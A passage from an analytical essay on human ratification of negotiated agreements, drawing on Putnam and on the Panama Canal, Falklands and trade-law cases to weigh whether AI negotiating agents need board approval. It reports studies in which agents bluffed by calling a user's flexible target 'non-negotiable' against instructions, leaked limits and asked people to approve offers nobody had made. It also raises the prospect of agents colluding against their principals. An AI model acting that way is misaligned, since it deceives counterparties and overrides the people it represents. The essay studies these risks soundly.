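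So the board that would accept 36 million can still help A, but only if it can send the offer back and B knows the board has time to wait, which it doesn't if the trial starts tomorrow.

Humphreys also finds that a negotiator gains from an approver with more extreme views on the issue that divides the two sides, but loses if the approver disagrees with it on something the two negotiators agree about. Suppose both negotiators want to keep the settlement confidential, but A's board wants publicity. B can then win the board's vote by offering a public statement, and pay less money.

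According to Putnam, when the International Monetary Fund was negotiating with Italy in 1977, its negotiator consulted Italian unions and left-wing leaders directly, then reworked the proposal to emphasise long-term investment without giving up the Fund's short-term demands. A tough approver may therefore get a concession that the negotiator would not have chosen.

In one of Humphreys's numerical examples, the approver lowers both negotiators' payoffs, from 9 and 10 to 8.3 and 9.7. Both negotiators were so impatient that each would have accepted the other's favourite terms at once, so the vote only added another demand to satisfy. He regards such cases as extreme exceptions and finds that, across a wide range of preferences, ratification helps a negotiator whose own approver prefers that negotiator's offers, as long as failure would hurt everyone.

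However, his model has an approver on only one side, and everyone in it knows what the others want. Tarar (2001), in *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints*, studies negotiations in which both sides face a constraint at home, which is closer to requiring a human on each side. If one side's constraint is high and the other's is low or medium, the first side gets a better deal than it would if neither were constrained, and the second gets a worse one.

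The prediction can reverse when the two sides have incomplete information, though a high constraint sometimes remains an advantage. In one equilibrium of Tarar's model, agreement comes so late that both sides are worse off than they would have been without constraints. In the lawsuit, for example, B might suspect that A's minimum of 55 million is a bluff and stay at 50 to find out, while both firms keep paying their lawyers. Doubt about whether A's board will approve also makes any agreement worth less to B.

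### The Panama Canal treaties

The talks over the Panama Canal in the 1970s met Schelling's conditions better than most negotiations do. The United States had controlled the canal and the land around it since the start of the century, and Panama wanted both back. Carter wanted an agreement because, in Putnam's judgement, he thought it was in the national interest, but many senators were opposed. A treaty needed the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, or 67 votes if all 100 senators voted. The Senate was harder to satisfy than Carter, and the Panamanians could see that.

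American negotiators used this. Putnam quotes a study by Habeeb and Zartman reporting that the secretary of state warned the Panamanians several times that the treaty would have to satisfy at least 67 senators. Carter also wrote to Omar Torrijos, Panama's leader, that further American concessions would seriously endanger approval.

Torrijos's vulnerability at home also gave Panama bargaining power. In 1977, American officials judged that delay would endanger his position, and that without him Panama would probably be impossible to negotiate with. Each side therefore had a reason to worry about the other's domestic politics.

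Carter and Torrijos signed two treaties in September 1977, one to hand the Panama Canal over to Panama at the end of 1999 and the other to guarantee the canal's neutrality. Panamanians approved them by about two to one in a referendum that October. They could only vote yes or no, whereas the US Senate, which voted later, could attach conditions.

In March 1978 the Senate approved the neutrality treaty by 68 votes to 32, one vote more than it needed. To win over wavering senators, Carter had accepted a condition from Senator Dennis DeConcini that gave the United States the right to use military force in Panama to reopen the canal if it closed. The condition caused an outcry among Panamanians, who had expected the treaties to end American intervention. Torrijos's government protested to other countries, and the agreement was in danger. Senate leaders then held talks with Panamanian representatives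 and drafted a reservation to the second treaty, stating that American action to keep the canal open would not amount to a right to intervene in Panama's internal affairs. The Senate approved that treaty in April, again by 68 to 32. Panama accepted the changes without a second referendum, and the two governments exchanged ratifications in June.

Under Putnam's rule that both sides must approve the identical text, DeConcini's condition counted as a refusal and a new offer, though Putnam concedes that reservations bend the rule somewhat. The case also resembles what Humphreys describes, since senators who were willing to approve a treaty held out for more and got it. But the later reservation took back part of what they had won, so the United States probably gained little.

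It is harder to tell whether the earlier warnings improved the terms, because nobody knows what Carter would have agreed to without a Senate to satisfy. The warnings do show that his negotiators thought the Senate gave them leverage. Needing the Senate's approval also had drawbacks. The White House offered senators inducements such as public works projects in their states, and Putnam thinks public controversy reduced both sides' room to negotiate. Each treaty would have failed if two more senators had voted no. Torrijos said afterwards that his forces would have attacked the canal if the Senate had refused to ratify.

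### When the negotiators are AI agents

An AI agent can tell the other side, truthfully or not, that its principal will refuse an offer. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 negotiations across seven games, with agents based on eight models. In some runs, one agent had a simulated user whom it could consult and who had to consent to the final deal. An agent presented its user's flexible preference as a fixed limit in 17.35 percent of runs with a simulated user and 2.92 percent of runs without one.

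In one run, the user said a figure was only a target and asked the agent not to make up a tougher limit. The agent then told the other side that the target was "non-negotiable". Agents with a user earned more overall, but this kind of bluff was barely correlated with how much the user earned (0.08). Agents may therefore bluff about their principals even when told not to, and gain little by it. If that becomes common knowledge, counterparties will probably discount such claims even when they are true.

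Telling an agent to be tough may not help much either. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents for 69 employees made 186 deals without asking their owners for approval. Some owners told their agents to bargain hard. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from their higher asking prices. After allowing for that, Anthropic found no statistically significant effect on selling prices, and aggressive buyers didn't pay significantly less. The stakes were low, since colleagues were trading cheap goods. The result still fits Schelling's argument, because an agent told to haggle can still concede.

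Even a true and visible veto works only if the other side takes it into account. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026), copies of one AI model represented three groups. One copy requested a plan, another chose the single plan to offer, and all three voted on it. If any copy voted no, every group got its fallback payoff. In one game, the fallback paid the groups 41, 42 and 42 points. The second representative asked for a plan that paid 51, 58 and 60, but the first offered one that paid 77, 33 and 71, which gave the second group less than its fallback. The second representative voted no, and every group got its fallback.

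Ali ran 60 such games in which the proposer was reminded that its offer needed three yes votes, and only 6 ended in an agreement that benefited every group. When the proposer also saw how many groups would gain from each plan, the number rose to 31. Across both versions, the representatives vetoed all 83 offers that would have made their own group lose points. The veto reliably prevented losses, but without the extra information it seldom led to anything better. The games had known payoffs, a single final offer and the same model in every role, so a stronger model or a human lawyer might well have anticipated the veto.

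Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found that AI negotiators could work out what the other side valued but didn't reliably use this knowledge to get better terms. Their final agreements also depended heavily on the opening offers. If that holds for lawsuits, A's minimum might matter mostly because it leads A's agent to open with a higher demand.

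A counterparty can check some claims about a principal. B could read A's rule that the board must approve any settlement, or confirm that A's agent has no means of signing one. But B would learn only that the board has a vote, not whether the board would refuse 50 million. The Senate's views were easier to check because senators speak and vote in public.

A could go further and let B inspect code that stops the agent from accepting less than 55 million. If A couldn't rewrite the code during the talks, that would be a real commitment. But the limit would be part of the agent's mandate, so this leverage doesn't require human approval. A human approver could even weaken the commitment, since B might hope that a person would relent.

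Ratification does have one advantage over a mandate here, because an agent can't leak a limit it doesn't know. Some models in Liu's benchmark often leaked theirs. A's board could keep its true minimum of 35 million from its agent and judge the terms when they arrive, but the agent would then bargain without knowing how far it could go. Putnam adds that binding instructions can rule out terms that both sides would have ratified.

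The argument is weakest if every agent has a tough approver to point to. Suppose each firm can choose between a board that looks only at the money and a tough one. A's tough board would refuse to accept less than 55 million, and B's would refuse to pay more than 45 million. If only A's board is tough, A gains 20 million and B gains 10 million. If only B's is tough, the gains are reversed. If both are tough, the case goes to trial and neither gains anything. This is the game of chicken, in which each side wants to commit first but both do worst if both commit. Human negotiators who see a deadlock coming over weeks of talks may find a quiet way to back down. AI agents could announce their limits within seconds of each other, and agents built on the same few models might all open with the same claim.

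Even without a collision, requiring approval on both sides can't increase both sides' shares. A settlement saves the two firms 30 million whatever the payment, so anything extra that A's board wins comes from B. Bargaining power is therefore a good reason for A to want its own approver, and perhaps to hope that B has none, but a poor reason for a law requiring approvers for everyone. A lawmaker could still support such a law if it helped weaker parties, but in Tarar's model the advantage goes to the side with the higher constraint, which may well be the stronger side.

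## The case against: delay, broken promises and breakdown

A law requiring human approval on both sides can't give both firms a larger share of the $30 million they save by avoiding a trial. Opponents argue that it also puts that saving at risk. They would have each principal set limits in its agent's mandate, and then treat whatever the agents agree to as final.

### What an uncertain promise is worth

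Suppose B's agent offers 50 million dollars, subject to a vote of B's board, and A thinks the board has a 90 percent chance of approving. If the board refuses, the case goes to court, where A expects to gain 35 million, and the delay will have cost each firm another 5 million in legal fees. If *x* is the offer, *p* the probability of approval and *d* the cost of the delay to each side, the offer is worth *px* + (1 − *p*)(35 − *d*) to A, which here is 45 + 3 = 48 million. A would therefore do just as well to accept 48 million from an agent that could bind B without a vote.

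B is also worse off. It pays 50 million nine times out of ten and otherwise loses 70 million (65 at trial and 5 from the delay), so its average loss is 52 million. Compared with a final agreement at 50 million, the two firms together expect to lose 4 million, because there is a 10 percent chance that they waste 30 million on a trial and 10 million on the delay. Both firms would have been better off with any final payment between 48 and 52 million than with the uncertain agreement at 50 million.

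The proposed rule requires both sides to approve. If each board approves 90 percent of the time, independently of the other, both approve only 81 percent of the time, and the expected joint loss rises to 7.6 million.

Governments do discount promises in this way. According to Putnam, a main obstacle to economic cooperation among Western countries in 1985–87 was the German fear that President Reagan, however sincere, could not deliver any cut he promised in the American budget deficit. France had relied on such a promise in 1919, when it moderated its demands on Germany partly in return for an American guarantee that the Senate never approved.

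The calculation assumes that the board is wrong to refuse and that a refusal leads straight to court. If the board can send the agent back for better terms, the loss may be no more than a few weeks' fees. The board may also have noticed a hidden cost in the terms, such as an admission of fault that would invite more lawsuits. Refusing costs B 20 million on average (70 instead of 50), so it makes sense if the hidden cost is larger than that.

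Without an approval stage, B's agent could commit it to a mistaken settlement. A would have accepted 48 million dollars in a settlement that needed no approval, whereas B expects to lose 52 million with the approval stage, so approval costs B up to 4 million. That is worth paying if the board catches mistakes that would otherwise cost B more than 4 million on average. At a cost of 4 million, B would break even if the board caught a 200 million dollar mistake in one settlement out of 50. Nobody knows how often AI agents would make mistakes of that size in a lawsuit.

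### Delay

An extra day matters little in most lawsuits. If a ten-week approval process costs each firm 5 million dollars, one day costs about 70,000 dollars. The objection to delay is much stronger when the dispute keeps causing damage while people review the settlement.

Suppose A and B instead run payment networks that normally pass transactions to each other. They quarrel over fees and cut each other off, which costs each firm 2 million dollars an hour. Without a settlement, each will finish rerouting its traffic through a third network in 24 hours, so the quarrel will cost them 96 million in total. Their agents agree on new fees within a minute. If the agreement is final, the firms save almost all of the 96 million. If the boards take six hours to approve it, the firms lose 24 million, and if the boards take a full day, the agreement saves nothing.

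If the rival cyber agents in SIPRI's scenario began to escalate, a ceasefire that had to wait for two cabinets to meet could also come too late. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, a summary of research on AI agents that can inspect one another, lists "AI flash wars" among the possible results of failed bargaining.

Defenders of human approval can answer that the agents should stop the damage first. A and B could reconnect their networks for two days at the old fees while their boards review the new ones. Such a truce carries little risk because it expires automatically. But it works only if the agents can agree to it without approval, so defenders who propose it concede that some agreements should be final without human review. It would also be harder to arrange between armed forces, because either side might use the pause to prepare its next attack.

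If A's agent misunderstands the fee schedule and its agreement is final, A is contractually bound by the mistake within the same minute. An hour of human review costs the two networks 4 million dollars, and whether it is worth that depends on how long the new fees will last.

### Why approvers refuse

Failed votes depend on negotiators being unsure what their approvers want. In 1996 the political scientist Keisuke Iida built a formal model in which an executive with this uncertainty risks an involuntary defection (Kibris 2010, *Uncertainty and Ratification Failure*).

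Asking the approver beforehand what it would accept may not help. Kibris models two executives bargaining over a single issue, one of whom needs the vote of a domestic group whose preferences only the group knows. The group can publicly announce what it would accept, but it faces no penalty for a false announcement. Under certain assumptions, the executives then learn nothing from the announcement.

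The lawsuit shows why. Suppose B's board would pay up to 60 million dollars but would like to pay less. When asked for its limit, it says 45 million. Everyone expects boards to understate their limits, so nobody believes the figure. A board whose limit really is 45 million gives the same answer and is not believed either, so the negotiators settle at 50 million and that board refuses. Kibris claims only that such failures are possible, since many negotiators who are unsure what their approvers will accept still reach deals that are approved.

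Firms may be better placed than governments here. Kibris assumes that the other side hears everything the approver says, but B's board can tell its agent the true limit in private. The board has little reason to mislead an agent that bargains faithfully for it, but if it expects the agent to leak the limit, it is back in Kibris's situation.

Kibris also finds that a legislature more hawkish than its executive prefers an executive who is averse to risk. A cautious negotiator presumably agrees only to terms somewhat better than the minimum the legislature would accept. B could write that caution into its agent's mandate to make a refusal less likely, but the agent would then reject some deals the board would have approved.

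Her main example is the Turkish parliament's vote on 1 March 2003 to reject an agreement that would have let 62,000 American troops cross southeastern Turkey to open a northern front in Iraq. Ships carrying 35,000 American soldiers were already waiting off the Turkish coast. On 6 February the parliament had agreed to let American advance teams modernise Turkish ports and airports, and the head of Turkey's negotiating team later wrote that this first vote had misled both sides about the second. The United States had to change its war plans at the last minute, which some commentators believe made the campaign much more costly.

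Critics see this as the danger of relying on an unapproved promise. But the Turkish majority objected to the number of foreign troops, the weak guarantees about the future of Iraq's Kurds and the small compensation. Those are reasons to refuse a bad bargain. An agent with final authority would have committed Turkey to taking part in a war on terms its parliament didn't want.

Approval can also catch a negotiator whose interests differ from the principal's. Kibris gives the example of plaintiffs' lawyers who work for a share of the winnings and may settle too early to avoid the expense of preparing for trial. AI agents don't have that motive, but some may agree too readily, as the weakest models did in Liang and Xu's simulated purchases.

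### Demands after a refusal

When B's board refuses 50 million, A is worse off than before the talks began, because B now knows that A would settle for 50. If B treats 50 as the most it will pay and the firms then split the difference between 35 and 50, the payment falls to 42.5 million. A's agent should foresee this and hold out for more in the first round, perhaps by refusing to go below 57. But if B's agent reasons the same way, the first round may fail even though both boards would have approved 50.

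Senator DeConcini's condition on the Panama Canal treaty was a demand of this kind, made after the negotiators had finished. *Reelection and Renegotiation* (Buisseret and Bernhardt, 2017) studies a related case, in which an election brings in a new government that wants better terms than its predecessor got. A Conservative government took Britain into the European Economic Community in 1973. Labour came to power the next year, reopened the terms and won concessions.

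In one model, a government that is more hostile to an agreement can threaten more credibly to walk away, so it can win a larger share of the gains. It is also more likely to walk away when cooperation is still worthwhile, which reduces the total gains. Voters who think the other side has more to give may elect a hostile government to win a larger share. Shareholders could choose a hard-line board for the same reason.

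But Britain's entry was already binding when Labour reopened it, so this evidence also counts against the opponents of approval. Making an agent's signature final would not prevent a second round of demands between states. It probably would between firms, because A could ask a court to enforce the settlement, so the objection is stronger for lawsuits than for treaties.

A refusal also raises suspicion, because a firm that chooses to back out (voluntary defection) can pretend that its board stopped it (involuntary defection). Suppose that four firms in five are honest and their boards refuse one settlement in ten, while the fifth has its board refuse every first settlement in the hope of a better one. After one refusal, there is a 71 percent chance that the firm is bluffing. If the other side always retaliates, it will punish an honest firm about two times in seven, but if it never retaliates,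 the trick will work. AI agents may make this worse, since Pan, Lyu and colleagues found that they sometimes claim limits that the people they represent never set. If settlements bind without ratification, firms lose this excuse, and one that doesn't pay is plainly in breach.

A negotiator's reputation for getting agreements ratified helps to some extent. Putnam thinks that the American trade negotiator Robert Strauss gained credibility abroad in the 1970s because he had shown he could get agreements through Congress. After Congress refused to abolish the American Selling Price, a 1974 law guaranteed a yes-or-no vote on trade agreements, which reassured partners that legislators would not rewrite the terms.

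Promises that depend on difficult domestic politics can also hold. Germany and Japan carried out their parts of the 1978 Bonn agreement more than six months before President Carter acted on American oil prices, so he could have broken his promise. He kept it, which Putnam attributes to the political and diplomatic consequences of reneging. An anonymous firm that negotiates with A only once would not face those consequences.

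### The talks over the Falklands

When a settlement fails, firms usually go to court, but states can go to war. From the mid-1960s, Britain and Argentina negotiated over the Falkland Islands, a British-governed territory of about 1,800 people that Argentina claimed as the Malvinas. Evidence from the Falkland Islands Review Committee, the official British inquiry into the origins of the Falklands War, supports Putnam's view that domestic politics defeated several tentative agreements.

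In August 1968, British and Argentine officials settled the text of a memorandum *ad referendum*, meaning subject to their governments' approval. Britain would recognise Argentine sovereignty as part of a final settlement once it was satisfied that the Falkland islanders' interests were secure. Members of the islands' council had seen an early draft and written to every member of Parliament. After protests in Parliament and the press, the cabinet dropped the memorandum that December, because Argentina would not accept that a transfer should depend on the islanders' wishes. Ministers knew this increased the risk of an attack.

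Ten years later, in Geneva, the two sides agreed in principle on scientific work in the outlying islands that Britain governed from the Falklands. The islands' councillors rejected the scheme as a foothold for Argentina, and in March 1979 British officials told the Argentines that Britain couldn't sign.

The British government then considered *leaseback*, under which Argentina would receive sovereignty and Britain would go on administering the islands for a fixed period. Nicholas Ridley, a junior minister, sounded out the islanders and told the House of Commons on 2 December 1980 that their wishes must guide any solution (Hansard, 1980). Members on all sides attacked leaseback. They held no vote, as there was no deal with Argentina to vote on, but their reaction had much the same effect as a refusal. John Nott, the defence secretary during the war, later recalled that the Commons had thrown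 the plan out, at a seminar published as *The Falklands War* (Dorman, Kandiah and Staerck, 2005).

The Falkland Islands Review Committee reports that British intelligence repeatedly judged that Argentina preferred to negotiate but might well use force if talks broke down. In February 1982 delegates in New York drew up a plan for a joint commission that would work on the dispute for a year. Argentina's foreign ministry then published the plan, contrary to what the delegates had agreed, and reserved the right to abandon it and choose another procedure. Argentine forces invaded the islands on 2 April.

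The American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, spent that month trying to arrange a settlement. On 17 April he cabled Washington that terms the Argentines accepted *ad referendum* grew tougher each time the ruling junta reviewed them (*Foreign Relations, 1981–1988, Volume XIII*). In *Alexander Haig*, an extract from his memoirs in Time, he wrote that the junta apparently needed the consent of every army corps commander and their naval and air force equivalents, so men who had taken no part in the talks could veto the results. He also wrote that the navy had pressed for the invasion, while the air force and the army were less keen.

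Haig thought he had a draft early on 19 April. As he was about to fly out, the Argentine foreign minister handed him a letter insisting that the negotiations end by 31 December with recognition of Argentine sovereignty. Haig called this bad faith, but the vetoes he describes sound more like involuntary defection, so even the mediator seems to have had trouble telling the two apart. His account should be treated with some caution because he was explaining the failure of his own mission.

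Lawrence Freedman, the British government's official historian of the war, puts less weight on approval. *Why Wars Don't Always End with Negotiations* argues that the two sides' central aims were incompatible. The junta would discuss how Argentina would get sovereignty but not whether it would, and Britain insisted on the islanders' right to decide their own future. Margaret Thatcher saw Haig's final draft as a "conditional surrender" and was prepared to resign rather than accept it. Her war cabinet asked Haig to put the draft to Argentina first, hoping that the junta would reject it, which it did on 29 April.

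Putnam therefore seems right that no terms could have satisfied both sides in April 1982. But by then the leaders themselves opposed the terms, so removing the approval stage would not have produced a deal. The failures of 1968 and 1979 fit his account better, because in both cases the negotiators had an agreement or something close to it. He also seems to go too far in saying that the war, which killed about 900 people, had become virtually inevitable. According to Freedman, the junta expected the invasion to lead to more talks, and Argentina would have done better to wait, since the islands' economy was weak and their population was shrinking.

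If both countries had let their officials make binding commitments in 1968, there might have been no war. But Britain would have promised, without the islanders' consent, to hand over the islands on conditions that its own government would judge to have been met or not. Whether that would have been better depends on how much weight the islanders' consent deserves against the lives lost, and supporters and opponents of human approval will probably disagree about that. But a government that cared about the islanders' consent would have required it in its AI agent's mandate, and the agents would then have failed to agree.

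### Agents that can show what they will do

Opponents of approval also point out that software, unlike a person, can in principle let the other side read its instructions and check how it will behave. Computer scientists and economists study this idea under the name *open-source game theory*.

Two states that agree to withdraw their troops from a border can face a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each gets 2 points if both withdraw and 1 if both stay. If only one withdraws, it gets 0 and the state that stays gets 3. Each state gets more points by staying, whatever the other does, so both stay and get 1.

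Suppose each state hands the decision to a program that can read the other's code. One program, CliqueBot, withdraws only if the other program is an exact copy of itself. If both states use it, both withdraw and get 2. If one state switched to a program that always stays, it would get 1, so neither has a reason to switch. Researchers call this a *program equilibrium*.

Cooperation that depends on programs being exact copies is fragile, since changing a single character ends it. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) also study a program that looks for a proof, up to a given length, that the other program will cooperate, and defects if it finds none. Two of these programs cooperate with each other if the permitted proofs are long enough, even though each one's cooperation seems to depend on the other cooperating first.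 In further experiments, programs had only partial information about their opponents, and they could sustain more cooperation when they had more information.

This research doesn't include a human approver, so the effect of an approval stage on such commitments has to be inferred. One side's program could prove that the other's agent will agree to withdraw, but not that the other's cabinet will let it. A person who can overrule the agent at the moment of withdrawal can get 3 points instead of 2 by keeping the troops in place. Each side would expect the other to do this, so neither would withdraw.

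An earlier vote does less harm. If neither side moves until both cabinets have approved, a refusal leaves each state with 1 point, and neither cabinet gains by refusing. If each cabinet has a 90 percent chance of approving, each state can expect 1.81 points instead of 2. The timing of approval therefore matters more than whether approval is required.

Real agents are a long way from these programs. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received one another's code, but analysing the code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it. Language models are better at this. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) showed models the code of 239 strategies and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model was right up to 88 percent of the time.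 Newer models would probably score higher, but a treaty needs more certainty than that. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also found that models told to deceive wrote programs containing feints.

The agents that bargain for firms are large neural networks, and nobody can prove what they will do the way they could for a short program. A and B could more realistically inspect a small piece of ordinary code that controls what the network may sign. That code could enforce an approval rule as easily as a final agreement.

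Duclaux and colleagues see cooperation between AI systems mainly as a danger. Developers want AI systems to monitor one another, but systems that can predict each other well might collude against the people relying on them. Two negotiating agents could likewise agree on terms that suit neither principal, and a human approver would be one of the few people able to stop them.

Credible commitments can also cause breakdowns. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni describes two agents that commit to their demands before they bargain. If one demands 50 percent of a resource and the other 70 percent, they can't agree, and each does whatever it planned to do without a deal. The result is the same as when A and B both have tough boards.

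*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* outlines a partial solution in which each agent adds a conditional promise that, if their demands clash, both will switch to an outcome that is better for both than fighting. Under strong assumptions, including that each side can fully trust the other's commitments, both agents have reason to add the promise, and neither does worse than under its least favourite efficient deal. This would prevent a nuclear war if each side would rather give in completely than fight. It would not help A, which would rather go to trial than accept nothing.

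Ratification would not help with locked-in demands either, because the agents would never reach a tentative agreement for the boards to vote on. To prevent that breakdown, someone at A or B would need the power to release its agent from the commitment during the talks, which would weaken the commitment.

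## The case for approving only some settlements

A board that votes on every settlement spends most of its time on good ones, but if it votes on none, it will eventually have to honour a bad one. The middle view is to require human approval only where its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and to arrange the process so that refusals are rare and do little harm.

### When a vote is worth its cost

Suppose A's agent negotiates a tentative agreement that has probability *q* of being bad, meaning that A would do better at trial. The board spots a bad agreement with probability *s* and refuses it, which saves A a loss of *L*. Requiring the board's approval therefore saves A *q*·*s*·*L* on average.

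Each day of review costs *c*, so a review of *t* days costs *c*·*t* whatever the board decides. The board may also refuse a good agreement by mistake. If it does so with probability *f*, and a good agreement is worth *G* to A, these mistakes cost *f*·(1 − *q*)·*G* on average. Approval pays when

*q*·*s*·*L* > *c*·*t* + *f*·(1 − *q*)·*G*

Suppose one agreement in 20 is bad and would cost A 20 million dollars, and the board spots half of these. Each review costs 200,000 dollars, about three days of legal fees in the lawsuit. The board also refuses 2 percent of good agreements, each worth 15 million dollars to A (its gain from a payment of 50 million). Requiring approval then saves an average of 500,000 dollars per agreement and costs 485,000, a net gain of only 15,000. If the board spots a quarter of the bad agreements, the saving falls to 250,000 dollars and A does better without a vote.

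A stricter board isn't necessarily better. If it spots 80 percent of bad agreements but refuses 10 percent of good ones, approval saves 800,000 dollars and costs about 1.6 million, because good agreements are 19 times as common as bad ones. The cost is lower if a mistaken refusal leads to more talks instead of a trial. The test also leaves out B, which pays for the same delay and loses its own 15 million when A's board refuses a good deal. A has no reason to count B's losses, but a lawmaker deciding whether to require approval should. Counting them doubles the cost of the less strict board to 970,000 dollars.

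The result depends heavily on *s*. Experiments with human overseers can suggest its value, and a firm can measure it for itself. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends planting proposals with serious errors among the real ones, blocking them before they take effect, and checking whether reviewers notice. It also recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. A low refusal rate is hard to interpret alone, because the agent may be excellent or the reviewers may not be reading the proposals.

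Asking for approval less often may raise *s*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the AI companies Perplexity and Anthropic both identify approval fatigue as a central weakness, because users who see many requests start approving them without looking. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to cause this fatigue deliberately or to show reviewers harmless-looking summaries.

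### Thresholds

The simplest arrangement is a monetary threshold. A's agent settles any dispute worth less than, say, 2 million dollars by itself, and the board votes on anything larger. Reading a small settlement can take nearly as long as reading a large one, but less money is at risk. If the lawsuit were a tenth as large but the review still cost 200,000 dollars, approval would save 50,000 dollars and cost about 230,000.

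Settlements below the threshold take effect without delay, and B can rely on the agent's signature. But A loses any bargaining power it had from needing its board's approval. If B knows the threshold, it can split a large claim into smaller ones that fall below it, or take its gain in something other than money. The forgotten patent claim would pass under any monetary threshold. In up to 20 percent of episodes in Liu's benchmark, some models told the other side what they could accept without approval, and the simulated counterparty exploited this.

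Mistakes in small deals can also add up. Liang and Xu point out that purchasing agents handle suppliers too minor to negotiate with one by one, so a systematic error is repeated across all those contracts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simple model of this problem. If errors stay isolated, a firm should review every action when an action's expected harm exceeds the cost of reviewing it, and none otherwise. If errors spread from one unreviewed action to others, reviewing some actions can be worthwhile even when each does little harm. In an example where the harm is a third of the review cost, the best policy is to review about a fifth of actions. The model is conceptual and the numbers are illustrative, but A could apply the idea by having someone read a random sample of its small settlements.

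Under the broader rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an agent should ask a human if it is not confident enough of success, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds its spending limit. Since A can't normally revive a claim it has settled, this rule would send almost every lawsuit settlement to a human, unless its terms gave A time to withdraw.

### Limits approved before bargaining

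The approver can also vote first. In 1934 Congress let the president negotiate tariff cuts within fixed limits and put them into effect by proclamation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Promotion Authority (TPA) and the Role of Congress in Trade Policy*. Each grant of authority expired after a set period, and Congress renewed it 11 times up to 1962. Foreign governments knew that a cut within the limits needed no further vote. They could also read in the law how far the president was able to go. (The negotiators of the Paris Agreement on climate later relied on existing presidential authority for a similar reason.)

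Limits set in advance remove the delay of ratification and the risk of a refusal, and a limit the other side can see gives the negotiator leverage. But they can rule out deals the approver would have accepted. An example from Putnam can be adapted to a firm choosing between a cash settlement and one in shares. Suppose 45 percent of the shareholders would accept cash but prefer a trial to shares, and another 45 percent would accept shares but prefer a trial to cash. The last 10 percent would accept either but prefer shares. Either settlement would win a yes-or-no vote by 55 to 45. If the shareholders vote first on which one their agent must seek, shares win by the same margin, and the agent then has to reject a cash offer they would have approved.

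### Signed spending mandates

Payment companies are building advance limits into software. Google's Agent Payments Protocol lets a shopper either approve an exact purchase or set limits and leave the agent to buy alone. The protocol uses the word "mandate" for both kinds of permission. An "open" mandate contains limits and is a mandate in the usual sense, while a "closed" one authorises a particular purchase. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a purchase without the shopper present works as follows:

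1. The agent drafts the limits, such as which goods to buy and how much to spend, ideally with a short expiry time.
2. A screen that runs on ordinary code, with no language model involved, shows the limits to the shopper, who signs them.
3. The agent chooses a purchase, and the merchant signs the exact order.
4. The agent signs the closed mandates and sends them with the open ones.
5. Ordinary code at the merchant and the payment companies checks that the purchase fits the limits, and rejects it if it doesn't.

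If the shopper is present, the same kind of screen shows the exact order, and the shopper signs the order instead. This prevents one of the failures in Liu's benchmark, where agents asked people to approve offers that nobody had made.

A similar system for settlements would let B confirm before signing that A's agent had the authority to settle. This would prevent disputes like the one over the 62 million dollars that B's agent promised without permission. But B must not learn A's minimum of 35 million. The payment protocol partly deals with this by having the merchant check the goods and the payment companies check the payment. A and B could have a bank check the settlement figure against A's limit and tell B only whether it passed. Neither the protocol nor the bank would catch a term that nobody had thought to limit.

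The FIDO Alliance (2026), which sets standards for signing in without passwords, announced in April that it would develop specifications for agent payments from Google's protocol and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent system. *Verifiable Intent* describes a tamper-resistant record of what a user authorised. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, says that banks and regulators still need to know what the user permitted and whether the agent kept to it. For a board, such a record would show who had set the limits, which helps with accountability even when nobody approved the final terms.

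### Consulting the approver during talks

An agent can ask its board about an offer before accepting it. This makes a later refusal less likely and moves much of the review into the talks, where the agent can keep working on other terms while it waits. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that is missing information and can either search for it or ask a person. The agent should search until a certain number of attempts have failed, and then ask. Another search is worthwhile if its chance of success, multiplied by the combined cost of the person's answer and the wait, exceeds the cost of searching. A's agent could likewise check its mandate and the firm's records before interrupting a director.

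Instructions at the start help but don't replace later contact. In negotiations run by Pan and colleagues, simulated users who gave guidance only at the start raised their payoffs by 7.0 percent, while those who stayed involved raised theirs by 13.7 percent.

Consultation can weaken a negotiator's position. Putnam notes that a negotiator who prepares supporters at home for a compromise finds it harder to look immovable abroad. A's agent can avoid this by consulting in private, provided it doesn't leak the answer.

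### The American Selling Price and the 1974 trade law

The failed agreement on the American Selling Price led Congress to change how it approves trade agreements. Under this customs rule, officials calculated the duty on some imported chemicals from the price of the American equivalent, which was usually higher than the import's own. If a foreign dye cost one dollar, the American equivalent cost two and the duty was 40 percent, the importer paid 80 cents instead of 40. The Harvard Crimson's *Obstacle to International Trade* traces the rule to protection against German competition around the First World War and reports that the chemical industry treated keeping the rule as a matter of life and death.

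Congress had authorised tariff cuts for the Kennedy Round of trade talks, but not a change to the American Selling Price rule. In *Expressing the Sense of Congress with Respect to Certain Trade Agreements*, the Senate Finance Committee objected to reports that American negotiators might offer one anyway. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress passed a resolution in 1966 instructing the Johnson administration not to negotiate such commitments. In June 1967 the negotiators still signed an agreement on the American Selling Price and another on antidumping duties. The Senate Finance Committee complained that they had no advance authority to do so, and Congress declined to carry out the agreements.

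So the negotiators failed to deliver a concession that Congress had said in advance it would not approve. Consulting Congress would have prevented this if the negotiators had listened. A yes-or-no vote probably would not have, since Congress objected to making the concession at all.

Foreign governments told Washington that they would not negotiate without some assurance of a timely vote in Congress. Under ordinary rules, Congress could amend the bill implementing an agreement so that the two no longer matched, or never vote on it. The Senate Finance Committee's *Bipartisan Trade Promotion Authority Act of 2002* (2002) explains that a country may hold back concessions if it expects to have to renegotiate after Congress considers the deal.

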